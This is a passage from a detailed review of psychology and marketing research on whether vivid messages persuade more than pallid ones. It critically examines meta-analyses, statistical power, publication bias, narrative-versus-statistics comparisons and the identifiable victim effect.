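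Small samples weaken Taylor and Thompson's suspicion that vividness has no effect ("if existent at all") more than their conclusion that the effect is "weak". If the effect were large (d = 0.8), more than 80% of experiments with 30 people per group would find a significant result, and Taylor and Thompson could hardly have missed it. They therefore had good reason to deny that vividness has a large and general effect on judgment.

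Small samples also can't explain why vivid messages sometimes did worse. If the true effect were 0.3 everywhere, an experiment with 30 people per group would find a significant advantage for the pallid message only about once in a thousand tries. Several such reversals suggest that the effect does change direction. In *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, Kisielius and Sternthal (1986) accept that vividness can help a message, harm it or, often, make no difference. They had argued in 1984 that the outcome depends on how favorable people find the information available in their minds. On that view, even a very large experiment could find no difference if vividness brought favorable and unfavorable thoughts to mind equally.

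### Why people believe in the effect anyway

Kisielius and Sternthal say that marketing practitioners commonly believe vivid messages are more persuasive. In "The vividness effect: Elusive or illusory?" (1988), Collins, Taylor, Wood and Thompson proposed an explanation for why so many people would believe this if vividness usually has little influence. In two experiments, people judged vivid messages to be more persuasive than pallid ones, but the vivid messages did not change their own attitudes more. Smith and Shaffer also cite this work as evidence that people remember vivid information better. If they are right, the experiments supported Nisbett and Ross's premise about memory but did not show the effect on judgment that was supposed to follow from it.

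These results suggest how a false belief in the effect could arise. Readers may well find a vivid message more enjoyable and easier to remember, and notice that they do. But because they never read the pallid version, they can't tell how much it would have changed their opinion. So they may assume that a striking message must be persuasive, at least to other people.

Experience would not necessarily correct them. Suppose a test audience rates the council's vivid leaflet 7 out of 10 for persuasiveness and the pallid one 5. The council distributes only the vivid leaflet, and 12% of residents write in to support the new pipes. The pallid leaflet might have drawn the same 12%, but the council has no way of finding out and will probably tell the next town that vivid leaflets work.

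Memory could strengthen the illusion. Suppose a woman comes across 100 vivid and 100 pallid messages, and ten of each kind change her mind. If she later remembers eight of those ten vivid messages but only two of the ten pallid ones, she will think vivid messages changed her mind four times as often. This explanation partly supports Nisbett and Ross because it relies on the availability shortcut. Vividness distorted her belief about what persuades her, even though the vivid messages were no more persuasive than the pallid ones.

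The belief is also common in academic writing. Pham and colleagues list the 1982 review among the research on vivid information, then state as a finding that such information carries disproportionate weight, citing three other studies, including the one on course choices. Freling and colleagues (2014), in *Involved but Inaccurate*, cite Taylor and Thompson to support the claim that anecdotes outweigh statistics. The review does support that claim, but as an exception to its main result, and a reader who knew the review only from such citations would confuse the two. Scribbr's web page *What Is Vividness Bias?* first states that vivid information inherently influences judgment more, but two paragraphs later it reports that studies suggest vividness affects only what people think would persuade others.

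The experiments by Collins and colleagues don't establish that the effect is entirely an illusion, because their samples were small. Suppose 40 people read each version of a message, and the vivid one has an advantage of 0.7 in rated persuasiveness and 0.3 in attitude change. The 0.7 is clearly significant, but with so few people the 0.3 is not, since its plausible range runs from about −0.1 to 0.7. A researcher who looked only at significance would report that vividness changed people's opinion of the message but not of the issue, even though the data would be compatible with a moderate effect on both.

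People form their opinion of a message while they read it, but they may have held their opinion on the issue for years. Better writing should therefore improve ratings of the message more than it changes attitudes, even if readers aren't mistaken about how persuasive the writing is.

In a better test, one group would predict how far each leaflet will move the average resident's rating of the need for new pipes, and researchers would then measure how far each one moves another group's ratings. If people predict that the vivid leaflet will add two points more than the pallid one, and it adds only half a point more, they are right that the effect exists but have overestimated it by a factor of four.

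## When vivid detail persuades, does nothing or backfires

Vivid messages sometimes persuade less than pallid ones, so psychologists and marketing researchers have looked for conditions that determine whether vividness helps or hurts. The proposed factors are how closely people attend to a message, what the details make them picture, where in the message the details appear, what else comes to mind, and how much people think about the message.

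### Attention

Frey and Eagly found evidence against Taylor and Thompson's attention-capture argument: vivid recordings did worse than less vivid ones with people who came across them by chance. When Frey and Eagly told people to pay attention, vividness had no effect on memory or persuasion. Blondé and Girandola calculate an effect on attitudes of −0.46 from 171 participants in this research, with a plausible range of about −0.8 to −0.2.

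Frey and Eagly attributed the harm to interference. Their data on how people processed the messages suggested that the colorful language, picturesque examples and provocative metaphors in the vivid messages got in the way of the essential meaning. The message about terrorist threats, for example, argued that publicity would give "these foaming martyrs" what they wanted. Someone who half hears this while filling in a form may picture the martyr and miss the point about publicity, but someone told to listen can take in both.

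Interference and attention capture therefore both predict that vividness makes no difference for attentive people. For everyone else, attention capture predicts that vividness helps persuasion, and interference predicts that it hurts. Frey and Eagly's results favor interference. Myers (2009), in *The Persuasion Effects and Mechanisms of Vivid Imagery Inducing Strategies*, describes studies in which Taylor and Wood (1983) played vivid or pallid radio messages under full or divided attention. None of the studies showed an advantage for vivid messages when attention was divided. This only partly supports interference, which predicts that vivid messages would do worse.

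Smith and Shaffer object that interference cannot explain why people in other experiments remembered vivid messages better. Vividness may also help at one stage of persuasion and harm at the next. 張 (2024), in *When Vivid Presentations Backfire*, argues that noticing a message and understanding it draw on the same limited attention, so a format that gets a message noticed can leave less attention for understanding it. Suppose that, of 1,000 people within earshot of a radio, a vivid message gets 500 to listen and a pallid one gets 300, but 10% of the vivid message's listeners follow and accept the argument, compared with 20% of the pallid one's. The vivid message then persuades 50 people and the pallid one 60. If the vivid message instead persuaded 15% of its listeners, it would persuade 75 people, more than the pallid one.

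Limited attention alone doesn't determine whether vivid detail persuades or backfires. 張 predicted that moving text would make people less willing to buy a product when they stood close to the display and more willing when they stood far away, and that moving pictures would have the opposite effect at each distance.

### Congruency

Smith and Shaffer suspected that the foaming martyr was the wrong image for the message. A reader who pictures a fanatic ready to die will probably want to know if he has threatened her flight, but the message argues that she shouldn't be told. They called the match between a message's vivid elements and its theme "vividness congruency". They expected congruent images to attract attention and bring relevant knowledge to mind, and incongruent ones to fill working memory with irrelevant thoughts or be so unpleasant that people stop thinking about the message.

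An image can be on topic and still be incongruent with the message. Smith and Shaffer give the example of a safe-sex advertisement, which they think would work better with images of people who have caught a disease than of people cheerfully having sex with several partners.

In Smith and Shaffer's first experiment, the congruent health message was the "bone-crushing" one, which improved recall. The imagery in the "snail's pace" message, which they called incongruent, was mostly irrelevant. It compared a non-smoker's lungs to ones that could inflate a balloon the size of a cow, and had the smoker at home watching reruns of Oprah. In a pilot test, readers of this version reported an average of 1.00 image consistent with the health advice, 2.00 neutral images and 0.92 that went against it. The averages for the congruent version were 2.82, 0.91 and 0.82, respectively. Smith and Shaffer admit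 that "incongruent" may be a misleading label.

Their second experiment returned to terrorist threats. They told 288 students that they were helping to check materials for a future study and gave them one minute to read a message against publicizing threats. In the congruent version, the callers were "zit-faced bozos" looking for a cheap thrill. The incongruent version kept the foaming martyrs. Half of the students read strong arguments and half read weak ones, such as the argument that panicking passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. People who read carefully should agree with strong arguments much more than with weak ones, while people who skim should agree with both about equally. The gap between the two is therefore a measure of how carefully people read. These are the average attitudes on a nine-point scale, where higher numbers mean more agreement:

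| Version | Weak arguments | Strong arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallid | 3.67 | 5.75 | 2.08 |
| Vivid, incongruent | 4.08 | 5.27 | 1.19 |
| Vivid, congruent | 3.90 | 6.49 | 2.59 |

The gap was significantly larger with congruent images than with incongruent ones. It is less clear whether either kind of image had any effect compared with the pallid message. A note in the article marks the difference between the gaps of 2.08 and 1.19 as significant, but the text reports it as nonsignificant, and the averages and spreads support the text.

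The differences were clearer among students who scored lower on "need for cognition", a questionnaire about how much people enjoy effortful thinking. With incongruent images, these students agreed about equally with strong and weak arguments. With congruent images, they distinguished strong arguments from weak ones better than readers of the pallid message did. Vividness made no detectable difference to the students who scored higher. However, the test of whether the two groups responded differently fell short of significance, so these results don't establish that vividness affects only people who dislike thinking hard.

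In this experiment, the congruent images raised agreement by 0.74 points when the arguments were strong and by only 0.23 when they were weak, so they did not give weak evidence the excessive influence that Nisbett and Ross worried about. The results for the incongruent images fit that worry better. Those images raised agreement with weak arguments by 0.41 points and lowered agreement with strong ones by 0.48, which made people less discerning about the quality of the arguments.

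But the images also changed the facts about the callers. Describing them as bored teenagers gives readers a reason not to publicize their threats, while describing them as would-be martyrs gives readers a reason to do so. The pallid message called them "pranksters", which is closer to the bored teenagers. Some of the apparent congruency effect may therefore be readers responding sensibly to different information about who makes threats. A cleaner test would keep the callers the same in every version and use vivid language only for details that have no bearing on how dangerous they are.

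Another difficulty is that a researcher who judges congruency after seeing the results can explain any failure by calling the images incongruent. Smith and Shaffer already knew that Frey and Eagly's messages had backfired when they classified the images as incongruent. Their own experiments were better, because they first had separate groups of people report or judge the images.

### Placement and argument strength

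*Figural vividness and persuasion* (Guadagno, Rhoads and Sagarin, 2011) studied the difference between "figural" vividness, which belongs to the main argument, and "ground" vividness, which belongs to the material around it. Blondé and Girandola explain that figural vividness should help persuasion, while ground vividness should distract people from the essential part of the message.

If figural vividness works by drawing attention to an argument, it should help strong arguments and hurt weak ones. A graphic account of the deaths that follow when travelers switch from planes to cars makes a serious cost hard to overlook, while a graphic account of a stained carpet makes it obvious how little is at stake. Ground vividness, by contrast, should weaken the influence of both strong and weak arguments.

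Smith and Shaffer's congruent images give a rough test, because they were part of the arguments. The images made strong arguments more persuasive. With weak arguments, agreement was 0.23 points higher than with the pallid version, with a plausible range of about −0.3 to 0.8. A small loss is therefore possible, but the experiment found no sign of one. For the research by Guadagno and colleagues, Blondé and Girandola calculate an effect of 0.24 with 164 students. The plausible range, about −0.2 to 0.7, is so wide that the comparison seems to have used only about half of the students. Because that range includes zero, the figure can't establish even that vividness helped.

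A vivid detail can be placed within an argument and still be incongruent with it. The foaming martyrs are in the middle of the first argument, so they should have helped if placement is what matters and hurt if congruency is. Frey and Eagly's results favor congruency. An introduction that describes a bombing is both outside the arguments and incongruent with them, so both accounts predict that it won't help. Blondé and Girandola describe figural details as both on the thesis and congruent with the arguments. Under that definition, testing figural details can't show which of the two qualities matters.

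### What comes to mind

Kisielius and Sternthal proposed a more general account, the availability-valence hypothesis. They argued that vivid information is rich in cues, so people connect it with more of what they already know and can more easily recall the resulting thoughts when they form a judgment. The judgment becomes more or less favorable depending on the valence of those thoughts, meaning how favorable they are.

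Vivid detail improves a reader's opinion only if the new thoughts are more favorable than the ones they replace. Suppose a reader can keep four thoughts in mind while she judges a camera, and her opinion is their average. A pallid advertisement gives her four thoughts, each worth +3, so her opinion is +3. A vivid one reminds her of a holiday on which she used a similar camera, and two thoughts of her own replace two from the advertisement. If hers are worth +1 each, her opinion drops to +2, even though all four thoughts are favorable. If hers are worth +3, her opinion stays the same, and if they are worth +5, it rises to +4.

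As Myers explains, Kisielius and Sternthal expected that people's own associations would usually be less favorable than an advertisement, because advertisers make their advertisements as favorable as they can. Vividness should therefore help when it makes people think about the message, and harm when it brings up their own associations. The same vivid detail should also have opposite effects on audiences with different memories, whereas the interference explanation predicts harm for anyone paying only partial attention, whatever they remember.

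In *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, Kisielius and Sternthal tested this in a series of experiments, using verbal descriptions and pictures to vary how much people thought about a message. They concluded that the results supported the hypothesis. Blondé and Girandola include three comparisons of words with pictures from this work:

| Students | Effect size d | Plausible range |
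|---|---|---|
| 90 | −0.28 | −0.7 to 0.1 |
| 58 | −0.46 | −1.0 to 0.1 |
| 58 | 0.16 | −0.4 to 0.7 |

The pictures did worse twice and better once, which fits an account in which vividness can help or hurt. But each range includes zero, so three small samples of an effect that never changes direction could also produce this pattern. Smith and Shaffer count this research among the cases where vivid messages did significantly worse, but these figures alone don't support that.

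Myers's more basic objection is that none of this research directly measured how favorable people's thoughts were. A researcher can infer that a vivid message brought favorable thoughts to mind if it succeeds and unfavorable ones if it fails, so the hypothesis fits any result and makes no predictions. The remedy is to have one group list and rate the thoughts that each version brings to mind, predict the direction of the effect from those ratings, and only then measure a second group's attitudes.

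There is also evidence against the idea that vivid information persuades because it is more available in memory. In *The Role of Vivid Information in Fear Appeals and Attitude Change* (1984), Sherer and Rogers separately varied three kinds of vividness in messages about problem drinking: emotional interest, concreteness, and closeness in time and space. Emotionally interesting information strongly affected people's intentions to protect themselves, and concrete information was memorable and affected their beliefs. Yet the data did not support availability in memory as the explanation for these effects. Sherer and Rogers measured the effects again after 48 hours, so their study was a fairly demanding test of that explanation. Their results also suggest that asking only whether "vividness" works may be too crude, since emotional and concrete details had different effects.

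### Elaboration

Psychologists use "elaboration" to mean thinking a message through and connecting it with other knowledge. McGill and Anand (1989) told half of their participants to elaborate on the vivid information, and vividness had an effect only on that half. Blondé and Girandola describe two possible reasons. Elaboration may make the information easier to retrieve, or it may lead people to form more mental images.

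Smith and Shaffer argue that vividness adds little for people who are already motivated to process a message carefully, and Frey and Eagly found no effect when they told people to pay attention. McGill and Anand found nearly the opposite, an effect only when they told people to make an extra effort. But the instructions differed. A person can, for example, listen carefully to a description of a camera without imagining herself using it.

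The experiment had only 30 participants. Treating them as two groups of 15, Blondé and Girandola calculate a d of 1.35, with a plausible range of about 0.6 to 2.1. With groups of that size, only a d of about 0.75 or more is significant. If the true effect were 0.3, an experiment like this would have about a 12% chance of finding a significant difference, and any significant estimate would be at least two and a half times too large. The claim that vividness worked *only* with the instruction is even weaker, because it rests on comparing one half of the participants with the other, and a moderate effect could easily go undetected among 15 people.

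In two later experiments, Keller and McGill (1994) found that easily imagined product features may have disproportionate influence when people evaluate a product by picturing it, but not when they evaluate it more analytically. How easy a feature was to imagine could change its influence without changing how important people said it was.

Comparing people's judgments with their own standards comes closer to testing for excess influence than most persuasion experiments do. Suppose a woman says that a short commute matters more to her than a balcony, but then pictures herself having breakfast on a balcony and rents the apartment with the long commute. By the standard she stated, the balcony swayed her too much. She could reply that imagining breakfast there taught her how much she would enjoy it, so her earlier statement was wrong. To find out which judgment was right, a researcher would have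 to ask her again after a few months in the apartment.

Keller and Block (1997) tried to explain why more thought sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Myers reports that they found an inverted U, with vivid information most persuasive when people put in as much effort as it demanded. People who put in too little don't understand the message, and those who put in too much start having thoughts of their own, which tend to be less favorable. This account combines parts of the others. It would also explain why Blondé and Girandola get overall effects near zero (−0.08, −0.17 and −0.08) for three of Keller and Block's experiments, since gains at one level of effort could cancel losses at another.

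An inverted U is also easy to fit to results after the fact. If vividness helped, effort must have matched demand, and if it hurt, effort must have been too low or too high. The explanation is testable only when researchers measure effort and demand beforehand. It also leaves some findings in conflict. Peracchio and Meyers-Levy (1997), whose work Myers also describes, varied whether an advertisement told a story or listed facts, and whether its picture and claims were together or apart. The effort these features demanded affected persuasion only among highly motivated readers, whereas in Smith and Shaffer's experiment vividness had its clearest effects among less motivated participants.

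### One message under every account

Smith and Shaffer's message also argued that publicity would frighten people away from flying and toward less safe ways to travel. The pallid version said that people would worry about air travel. The congruent version had them worrying about "planes plummeting out of the sky" and choosing "bloody" alternatives. Suppose the argument is strong, and that one traveler half reads it in a departure lounge while another has instructions to concentrate on it. Compared with the pallid wording, the vivid wording should have these effects:

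| Account | Half-attentive traveler | Concentrating traveler |
|---|---|---|
| Attention capture | More persuasive | No difference |
| Interference | Less persuasive | No difference |
| Congruency | More persuasive | Little difference |
| Placement | More persuasive | More persuasive, unless she already weighs the argument fully |
| What comes to mind | Depends on her thoughts | Depends on her thoughts |
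| Elaboration | No difference | More persuasive if she thinks the details through |

The same vivid message can remind two travelers of different things. If one has lost a cousin in a car crash, the word "bloody" may remind her of it, and she agrees that scaring people onto the roads would be a disaster. If the other is afraid of flying, she may picture the falling plane, decide that she would want to know about any threat to her own flight, and agree with the message less than if she had read the pallid version. Smith and Shaffer's pretest can't rule this out, because images that most people find congruent may be incongruent for her.

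If the carpet argument is used instead, the predictions based on congruency and placement should reverse for anyone who reads more carefully because of the vivid wording. Interference still predicts that a half-attentive traveler will take in less, but missing a bad argument does little to weaken the message and may make it more persuasive.

The accounts make more similar predictions about the foaming martyrs. For a half-attentive traveler, interference predicts that the image will make the message less persuasive because any striking image distracts her, and congruency predicts the same because this image works against the message. Kisielius and Sternthal's account also predicts this if the image makes her think about her own safety. Frey and Eagly's result therefore counts against attention capture but doesn't show which of these three explanations is right.

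The congruent message is a better test of the two explanations, because interference predicts that half-attentive people will find it less persuasive than the pallid version, while congruency predicts the opposite. Smith and Shaffer came close to running this test. They never told their readers to pay special attention, and the images seemed to help the less motivated ones rather than distract them. But people given a page and one minute to read it still pay more attention than people who overhear a recording.

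A better test would play congruent vivid recordings and pallid ones to people busy with something else and to people told to concentrate. If the vivid recording had an advantage of d = 0.3 in one condition and none in the other, the experiment would need about 1,400 people in four equal groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the conditions. Smith and Shaffer had 288 people in six groups.

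## What the pooled studies show

In a 2016 meta-analysis, Blondé and Girandola pooled the results of 43 experiments from the 27 usable articles they found. In each experiment, researchers had randomly given people a vivid or a pallid message. Vivid messages were more persuasive on average, with a d of 0.31 for attitudes (plausible range 0.18 to 0.43) and 0.39 for intentions, such as the intention to stop smoking (0.23 to 0.56).

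Blondé and Girandola report 7,575 participants, but they add the 4,468 people in the attitude comparisons to the 3,107 in the intention comparisons, which double-counts people in the 17 experiments that measured both. The experiments they list had 5,188 participants in total. About four in five experiments used students, and about as many took place in the United States.

### How reliable the average is

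Blondé and Girandola repeated their calculation with various experiments left out. The number of experiments is in brackets:

| Experiments included | Attitudes | Intentions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 (37) | 0.39 (23) |
| Without negative results | 0.43 (29) | 0.46 (20) |
| Without outliers (unusually extreme results) | 0.17 (31) | 0.22 (19) |
| Without small experiments | 0.22 (25) | 0.32 (18) |

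The meta-analysis calls its evidence "strongly reliable" because vivid messages kept a significant advantage each time some results were left out. But leaving out six extreme results cut the effect on attitudes almost in half. Dropping the negative results doesn't test robustness, because it can only raise the average. If 37 experiments with 60 people each tested something that had no effect, about half the results would be negative by chance, and the rest would average about 0.2.

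A bigger concern is publication bias, which arises when researchers publish striking results but not disappointing ones. It affects small experiments most, because they need a large effect to reach statistical significance. In Blondé and Girandola's list, the 11 attitude experiments with fewer than 60 people have a simple average effect of 0.68, while the seven with more than 180 people average 0.25. One of the small experiments, with 40 students, found an effect of 1.82. The difference could have an innocent explanation, such as more striking materials in the small studies, but missing null results would produce the same pattern.

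A funnel plot helps reveal publication bias by graphing each experiment's effect against its precision, so that small experiments scatter at the bottom and large ones cluster near the top. If small experiments with disappointing results are missing, one side of the bottom is empty. Blondé and Girandola's plots were lopsided in this way. They then ran Egger's test, which checks whether less precise experiments found larger effects, and got p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions. Because neither was below 0.05, they concluded that publication bias was unlikely.

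That conclusion doesn't follow. A p of 0.07 means that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 7% of the time, which is weak evidence of a problem. The test also often misses real asymmetry when there are only a few dozen experiments, so many meta-analysts use a threshold of 0.10, and both results fall below it.

Before pooling the results, Blondé and Girandola had to drop 30 of the 57 articles that met their criteria because they couldn't get the full text or the figures they needed. They also excluded non-significant results reported without averages and spreads. Researchers who find no difference often write only that the result was not significant, so this rule probably removes more small effects than large ones. If the 30 missing articles had an average effect of zero and each article counted equally, the effect on attitudes would fall from 0.31 to about 0.15,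 or from 0.17 to 0.08 without the outliers. An average of zero is a pessimistic assumption, because an article can be hard to obtain for reasons unrelated to its results.

The large experiments are the best reason to think that some effect would remain after correcting for selective publication. The largest, with 445 students, compared abstract with concrete wording in an advertisement and found an effect of 0.26. That result comes from an unpublished manuscript, so selective publication can't explain it.

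The meta-analysis also combines the two claims called the vividness effect. Eight of the 37 attitude experiments tested testimonials, case histories or anecdotes, often against statistics or neutral information. Pooling the other 29 with a standard method gives an effect of about 0.25, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.4. This is closer to an estimate of vividness with the content held constant, although many of the 29 added pictures that may have carried extra facts. The largest effect in the whole list, 2.22 for intentions, came from an experiment that compared narratives with statistics.

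An effect on attitudes of somewhere between 0.1 and 0.25 therefore seems a reasonable guess. If the effect is 0.17 and the town council's pallid leaflet persuades exactly half of its readers to support new water pipes, a vivid leaflet would persuade about 57%. A randomly chosen reader of the vivid leaflet would be more favorable than a randomly chosen reader of the pallid one about 55% of the time. That difference could decide a close vote, but nobody would notice it by talking to a few residents. An experimenter would need about 1,090 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. Half of the experiments in the meta-analysis had 96 people or fewer, and with 96 the chance is about 13%.

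### Why the average is a poor guide to any one message

Results varied between experiments much more than chance would explain. Blondé and Girandola estimate that about three quarters of the variation in the attitude results reflects real differences between experiments. But a council can't work out from that proportion how badly a vivid leaflet might do.

In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) used data from 1,149 studies to examine 30 message design choices. For each choice they calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the effects of about 95% of similar future experiments should fall. Across the 37 experiments on vividness and attitudes, the average correlation (r) is 0.15, and the prediction interval runs from −0.17 to 0.44. In terms of d, the average is roughly 0.30 and the interval runs from roughly −0.34 to 0.98.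 If the true effects follow a bell curve, about one vivid message in six is less persuasive than its pallid counterpart.

For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval included both positive and negative effects, so vividness is typical in this respect. Its average is above the median of 0.10. It is also not far below the 0.19 for using strong arguments instead of weak ones, although the two figures come from different studies and their plausible ranges overlap. It is fair to call the vividness effect small, but most effects of this kind are small. O'Keefe and Hoeken advise people to choose the version that does better on average without counting on it.

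### What the moderators explain

Because the effect varies this much, Blondé and Girandola's tests of what might separate the successes from the failures are useful. They tested ten features, called moderators, on both attitudes and intentions. About one of the 20 tests should have come out significant by chance. Five did, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them.

Memory was one of the five. For each additional item that an experiment's participants recalled on average, the effect of vividness was larger by about 0.22 for attitudes and 0.34 for intentions. Blondé and Girandola take this as support for Nisbett and Ross's idea that vivid information persuades because it is easy to recall. But only eight experiments on attitudes and four on intentions had usable recall data. The experiments also used different messages, and people can recall more items from a message that contains more.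 Comparing average recall across experiments does not show whether people who read the vivid version remembered more than people who read the pallid version, or whether remembering more changed their judgments, and Nisbett and Ross's idea depends on both.

The test of congruency had more data, from 31 experiments on attitudes and 22 on intentions, and showed no significant difference between congruent and incongruent details. For attitudes, congruent details had an advantage of only 0.09. This counts somewhat against Smith and Shaffer's theory, but the plausible range for that advantage is −0.21 to 0.39, so congruency could still matter a good deal.

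The classification is also debatable. One author did all the coding, and only ten of the 31 experiments were classed as incongruent. One of those ten, on advertising design, found an effect of 0.95, which raises the group's simple average from 0.14 to 0.22. The 21 congruent experiments average 0.34. Where an experiment had more than two versions, Blondé and Girandola compared only the most vivid with the least vivid. The effect of 0.30 that they list for Smith and Shaffer must come from the congruent version, because the incongruent one, with the foaming martyrs, left average agreement practically unchanged. The incongruent group therefore includes no result from this experiment, even though it was designed to test congruency.

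Two other results fit Kisielius and Sternthal's view that vividness works through the thoughts it brings to mind. The effect on attitudes was 0.41 larger for positive topics, such as products for sale, than for negative ones, such as disease (26 experiments). It was also larger where people wrote down more positive thoughts, but only six experiments counted them. Neither result held for intentions.

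### How the 1982 verdict can also be right

The pooled effect in the meta-analysis is 0.31, whereas Taylor and Thompson in 1982 called the laboratory effect weak if it existed at all. The two can differ partly because they describe almost entirely different experiments. Only one of the 43 experiments in the meta-analysis dates from before 1982.

Yet a reviewer could reach either verdict from the same results. Among Blondé and Girandola's 37 attitude experiments, 16 found a significant advantage for the vivid message, one found a significant advantage for the pallid message, and 20 found no significant difference. A reviewer who counts significant results can truthfully report that most of the experiments failed to find a benefit, even though 29 of the 37 results, significant or not, favored the vivid message. If vividness did nothing and no results were missing, at least 29 of the 37 would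 favor the vivid message only about once in 2,700 tries.

Taylor and Thompson also asked whether vividness works consistently, whereas a pooled average shows whether it helps overall. The prediction interval supports their answer about consistency, and the average cautiously supports an overall benefit. Blondé and Girandola conclude that the effect, "if existing, is somewhat weak", and suggest that its weakness may explain why the experiments had disagreed for so long.

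### Stories against statistics

Later meta-analyses do not support Taylor and Thompson's exception, that case histories usually beat statistics, as a general rule. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of narrative and statistical evidence*, Allen and Preiss (1997) pooled 15 investigations and found that statistics were more persuasive, with an r of 0.10, or a d of about 0.2. When O'Keefe and Hoeken pooled the same results again, allowing the true effect to differ between experiments, the advantage for statistics shrank to 0.04 and was no longer significant.

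A larger meta-analysis by Xu (2022), *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence*, pooled 65 comparisons with 13,113 participants and found almost no difference between the two kinds of evidence (r = 0.016, plausible range −0.014 to 0.045). *The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025) covered 30 systematic reviews and found mixed evidence when narratives were compared with statistics. Narratives did have an advantage over other kinds of comparison message, so studies that don't compare them with statistics can make them look stronger.

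An average near zero can hide effects in opposite directions. Zebregs and colleagues (2015), in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, pooled each outcome separately and found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had more influence on intentions. They suggest that this is because statistics appeal more to thinking, which mainly shapes beliefs and attitudes, and narratives appeal more to feeling, which has a larger role in intentions. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found a similar pattern. Narratives increased people's intentions and their sense of risk, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended on conditions such as whether the figures were local. These results fit the finding by Betsch and colleagues that stories swayed people's non-numerical sense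 of a risk more than their probability estimates.

Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, explain the conflict differently. In their meta-analysis of 61 papers, anecdotes had more influence than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, because the threat was severe, the issue concerned health or the outcome affected them personally. Statistics had more influence when people were less emotionally engaged.

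Both explanations can be true. A smoker who reads about a man with lung cancer may become keener to quit without changing her estimate of the risk, and this may happen more often with cancer than with car insurance. Meta-analyses that mixed outcomes and topics in different proportions would then get different averages, and Allen and Preiss could have found an advantage for statistics because their 15 investigations leaned toward outcomes or topics that favor statistics.

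But the results on health conflict more directly. Freling and colleagues report that anecdotes persuade more than statistics on health issues, while Xu found no significant difference for either health or non-health messages. Stories did have a significant advantage in Xu's data when a health message recommended ways to prevent an illness, so the disagreement may depend partly on which health messages each meta-analysis included. O'Keefe and Hoeken's work is a reason to be careful with explanations that rely on such conditions. In 90 of the 93 cases they examined where a meta-analysis had specified one condition under which a message should work, the prediction interval still included effects in both directions. Even if anecdotes persuade more than statistics on average when the stakes are emotional, a particular anecdote may not.

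Better evidence for the emotional explanation comes from experiments that change how people feel about a choice while the evidence stays the same. Freling and Yang gave 293 people a choice between two car insurance policies for a long trip abroad. One had better customer satisfaction ratings, and a colleague's experience favored the other. People relied less on the anecdote when the researchers increased their involvement without making them feel vulnerable, but more when the researchers increased it by making them feel vulnerable. In further experiments, the effect of vulnerability was stronger among people who tend to think about things in context rather than in isolation.

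This comes close to showing excess influence. Freling and Yang point out that the better of two drugs stays better however likely the patient is to catch the disease. Feeling vulnerable is a reason to choose carefully, but it doesn't justify trusting a colleague's single experience over the ratings of many customers. However, a vulnerable traveler may care more about how the insurer handles a serious claim, and a colleague's detailed account could tell her more about that than an average rating.

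The near-zero averages mean different things in the two kinds of comparison. In a same-content comparison, a difference of zero means that vividness had no effect. In a case-versus-statistic comparison, it means that one case was as persuasive as a summary of many, and treating the two as equal would be a serious mistake for the car buyer. Xu's result therefore neither refutes Nisbett and Ross nor proves them right. If the statistics in those experiments were much stronger evidence than the stories, people gave either the stories too much weight or the statistics too little. But a story can include reasons that a percentage leaves out, and readers may have had little cause to trust the numbers.

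### The identifiable victim

Charities have long acted on a related idea, the identifiable victim effect, which holds that people give more to help a specific person than to help anonymous or statistical victims. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) compared a case with statistics and found that people gave more after reading about one needy girl than after reading statistics about hunger. Other experiments compare one named and pictured victim with one unidentified victim, which is closer to a same-content comparison. Both kinds of experiment measure generosity, so even a reliable effect would not show that donors had misjudged any evidence, since a donor can give to a named child while knowing that millions of others are hungry.

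When Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results in 2016, they found an r of only 0.05, or a d of about 0.1. Even this may be too high. In a peer review, Feldman points out that the three studies with the most statistical power in their data found effects close to zero. One of them found an r of 0.004 with 12,802 participants, about 80% of the 15,967 people in the data, but a meta-analysis that allows the true effect to vary between studies doesn't weight them in proportion to their size.

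Maier and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed Lee and Feeley's data with a method that corrects for publication bias. According to Feldman, their corrected estimate was an r of 0.002, and the data were about 15 times as probable if the effect did not exist as if it did. That likelihood ratio is fairly strong evidence against the effect. Maier and colleagues also repeated the study by Small and colleagues and found no sign of the effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that the type of victim explained 0.0% of the variation in responses, with a plausible range of up to 0.3%. The top of that range corresponds to a d of about 0.11, so the experiment rules out anything but a very small effect in the population and setting it tested.

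Kogut and Ritov reported a narrower form of the effect in 2005, in which identifying a victim made a difference only when there was a single victim. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated one of the 2005 experiments with 2,003 Americans online in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*. They registered their plan in advance so that they couldn't adjust the analysis to suit the results. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, they found no difference in willingness to contribute between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one. Feldman co-authored both replications, so they are not fully independent.

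The correction to the estimate for victims lowered r by about 0.05. Subtracting the same amount from the 0.15 for vividness in general would leave 0.10, a d of about 0.2. But the right correction for vividness could be larger or smaller, since it depends on which experiments researchers ran but never published.

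## Memory, correction and details that prove nothing

Nisbett and Ross thought that vivid information sways people partly because they remember it better, but the pooled experiments had too little recall data to test this properly. If Nisbett and Ross are right, vividness should matter little straight after people read a message, when they still remember most of it, and more later, when they have forgotten the dull parts.

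Reyes, Thompson and Bower (1980) tested the effect of vivid evidence with a mock trial for drunk driving. In one version of the evidence, the defendant staggered against a table and knocked a bowl to the floor. In another, the bowl was full of guacamole, which splattered over a white carpet. Vividness made no difference to people's judgments straight after they read the evidence, but two days later they leaned toward whichever side had presented the vivid evidence.

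The delay suggests that forgetting was responsible, but people might also have kept thinking about the guacamole. Shedler and Manis (1986) tested the role of memory more directly by measuring both recall and judgment. Their participants read arguments about whether a mother was fit to have custody of her son. A vivid argument might mention that the boy brushed his teeth with a Darth Vader toothbrush. Vividness affected both what people recalled and how they judged the mother, but there was no statistical evidence that recall explained the judgments.

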